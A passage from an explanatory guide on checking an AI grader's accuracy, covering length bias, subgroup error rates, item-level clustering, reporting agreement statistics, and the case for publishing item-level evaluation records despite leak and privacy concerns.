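The grader overscores long responses by 12.5 points and underscores short ones by 8.2. The margins of error are about 6.6 and 3.2 points, so neither error is likely to be due to chance. The grader scores long responses 17 points higher than short ones, but after correction for these errors, short responses are four points ahead. The margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so the two groups could be equally good.

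The balance also depends on the mix of long and short responses. If an update made 60% of the responses long instead of 40%, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the grader's score would rise from 70.0% to 73.3% while the true pass rate fell from 69.9% to 69.1%. The company would mistake a change in style for an improvement, even though its check of the original model had found almost no net error.

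It is best to choose the groups before looking at the errors, because if the company tested 20 groups, each with a 95% interval, we would expect one to appear biased by chance alone. The company should also sample more heavily from any small group it cares about, since a group of 100 responses would contain only about 20 of the 400 reviewed.

Item-level results can reveal groups of items that matter but that nobody has labelled. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyses a test of deduction in which models work out which animal a character fears. Grouping the items by which models got them right produced three clusters, which largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name rather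 than how well it reasoned.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues group questions by clustering those for which a model produces similar probabilities. They then measure how evenly the model performs across the groups with a number from 0 to 1, called Harmony, which they recommend reporting beside accuracy. A low value is a reason to look more closely, but because Harmony is calculated from the grader's scores, a low value can come from a real difference in ability or from a grader that treats groups differently, and only reference judgements within each group can show which.

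### 9. Report the results and release the records

The report should give the four-cell table, which yields a kappa of 0.67 for this grader. It should also state:

- how the company chose the sample and kept its reviewers blind
- the net and gross error with their intervals, next to the limits set in advance
- the net error for each group
- how often the reviewers disagreed, and how often the grader disagreed with itself

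The company can then say that the model meets its 65% requirement, but that the grader's verdicts are not accurate enough for choosing which responses to publish or for comparing long responses with short ones.

Other people who also have the item-level records can check these results and ask questions the company didn't think of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish these records by default. OpenEval, an archive built by the same researchers, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The database that Batzner and colleagues created covers over 22,000 models, but the file for item-level results is optional, and they note that such data is still rare in published evaluations.

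One objection is that published test items can end up in a model's training data, which makes the test useless. According to the proposal, a public list of items also helps developers filter them out and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. Land and Bikel's work gives some support for this. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models, a difference that nobody could have noticed from its overall score. The model may have trained on the benchmark's data, but it may also have been tuned too closely to that kind of test.

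But detecting a leak doesn't repair the test. The proposal therefore suggests keeping some items secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or waiting a fixed time before publishing the items. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work. A gap between scores on public and secret items, for instance, is evidence of a leak only if the two sets are equally hard.

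Privacy is a stronger objection for this company because customers' questions may contain names and account details. Verified access would not remove the company's legal duty to protect that information.

Publishing the responses takes little work, because they already exist and the company only needs to convert, check and upload them. Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the output of three common evaluation programs. The human review takes more work. Two reviewers judge each of the 400 responses, and a third judges the 38 disputed ones. At five minutes each, these 838 judgements take about 70 hours.

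If the company can't publish the questions or responses, it can still release a table with a random identifier for each item, the grader's verdict, each reviewer's verdict and the length group. The table would contain no test text or customer data. Outsiders could use it to recalculate every error rate in the example and, if the company kept the same identifiers for its next model, to count the gains and losses between the two models. They couldn't judge for themselves whether a verdict was right without reading the response.
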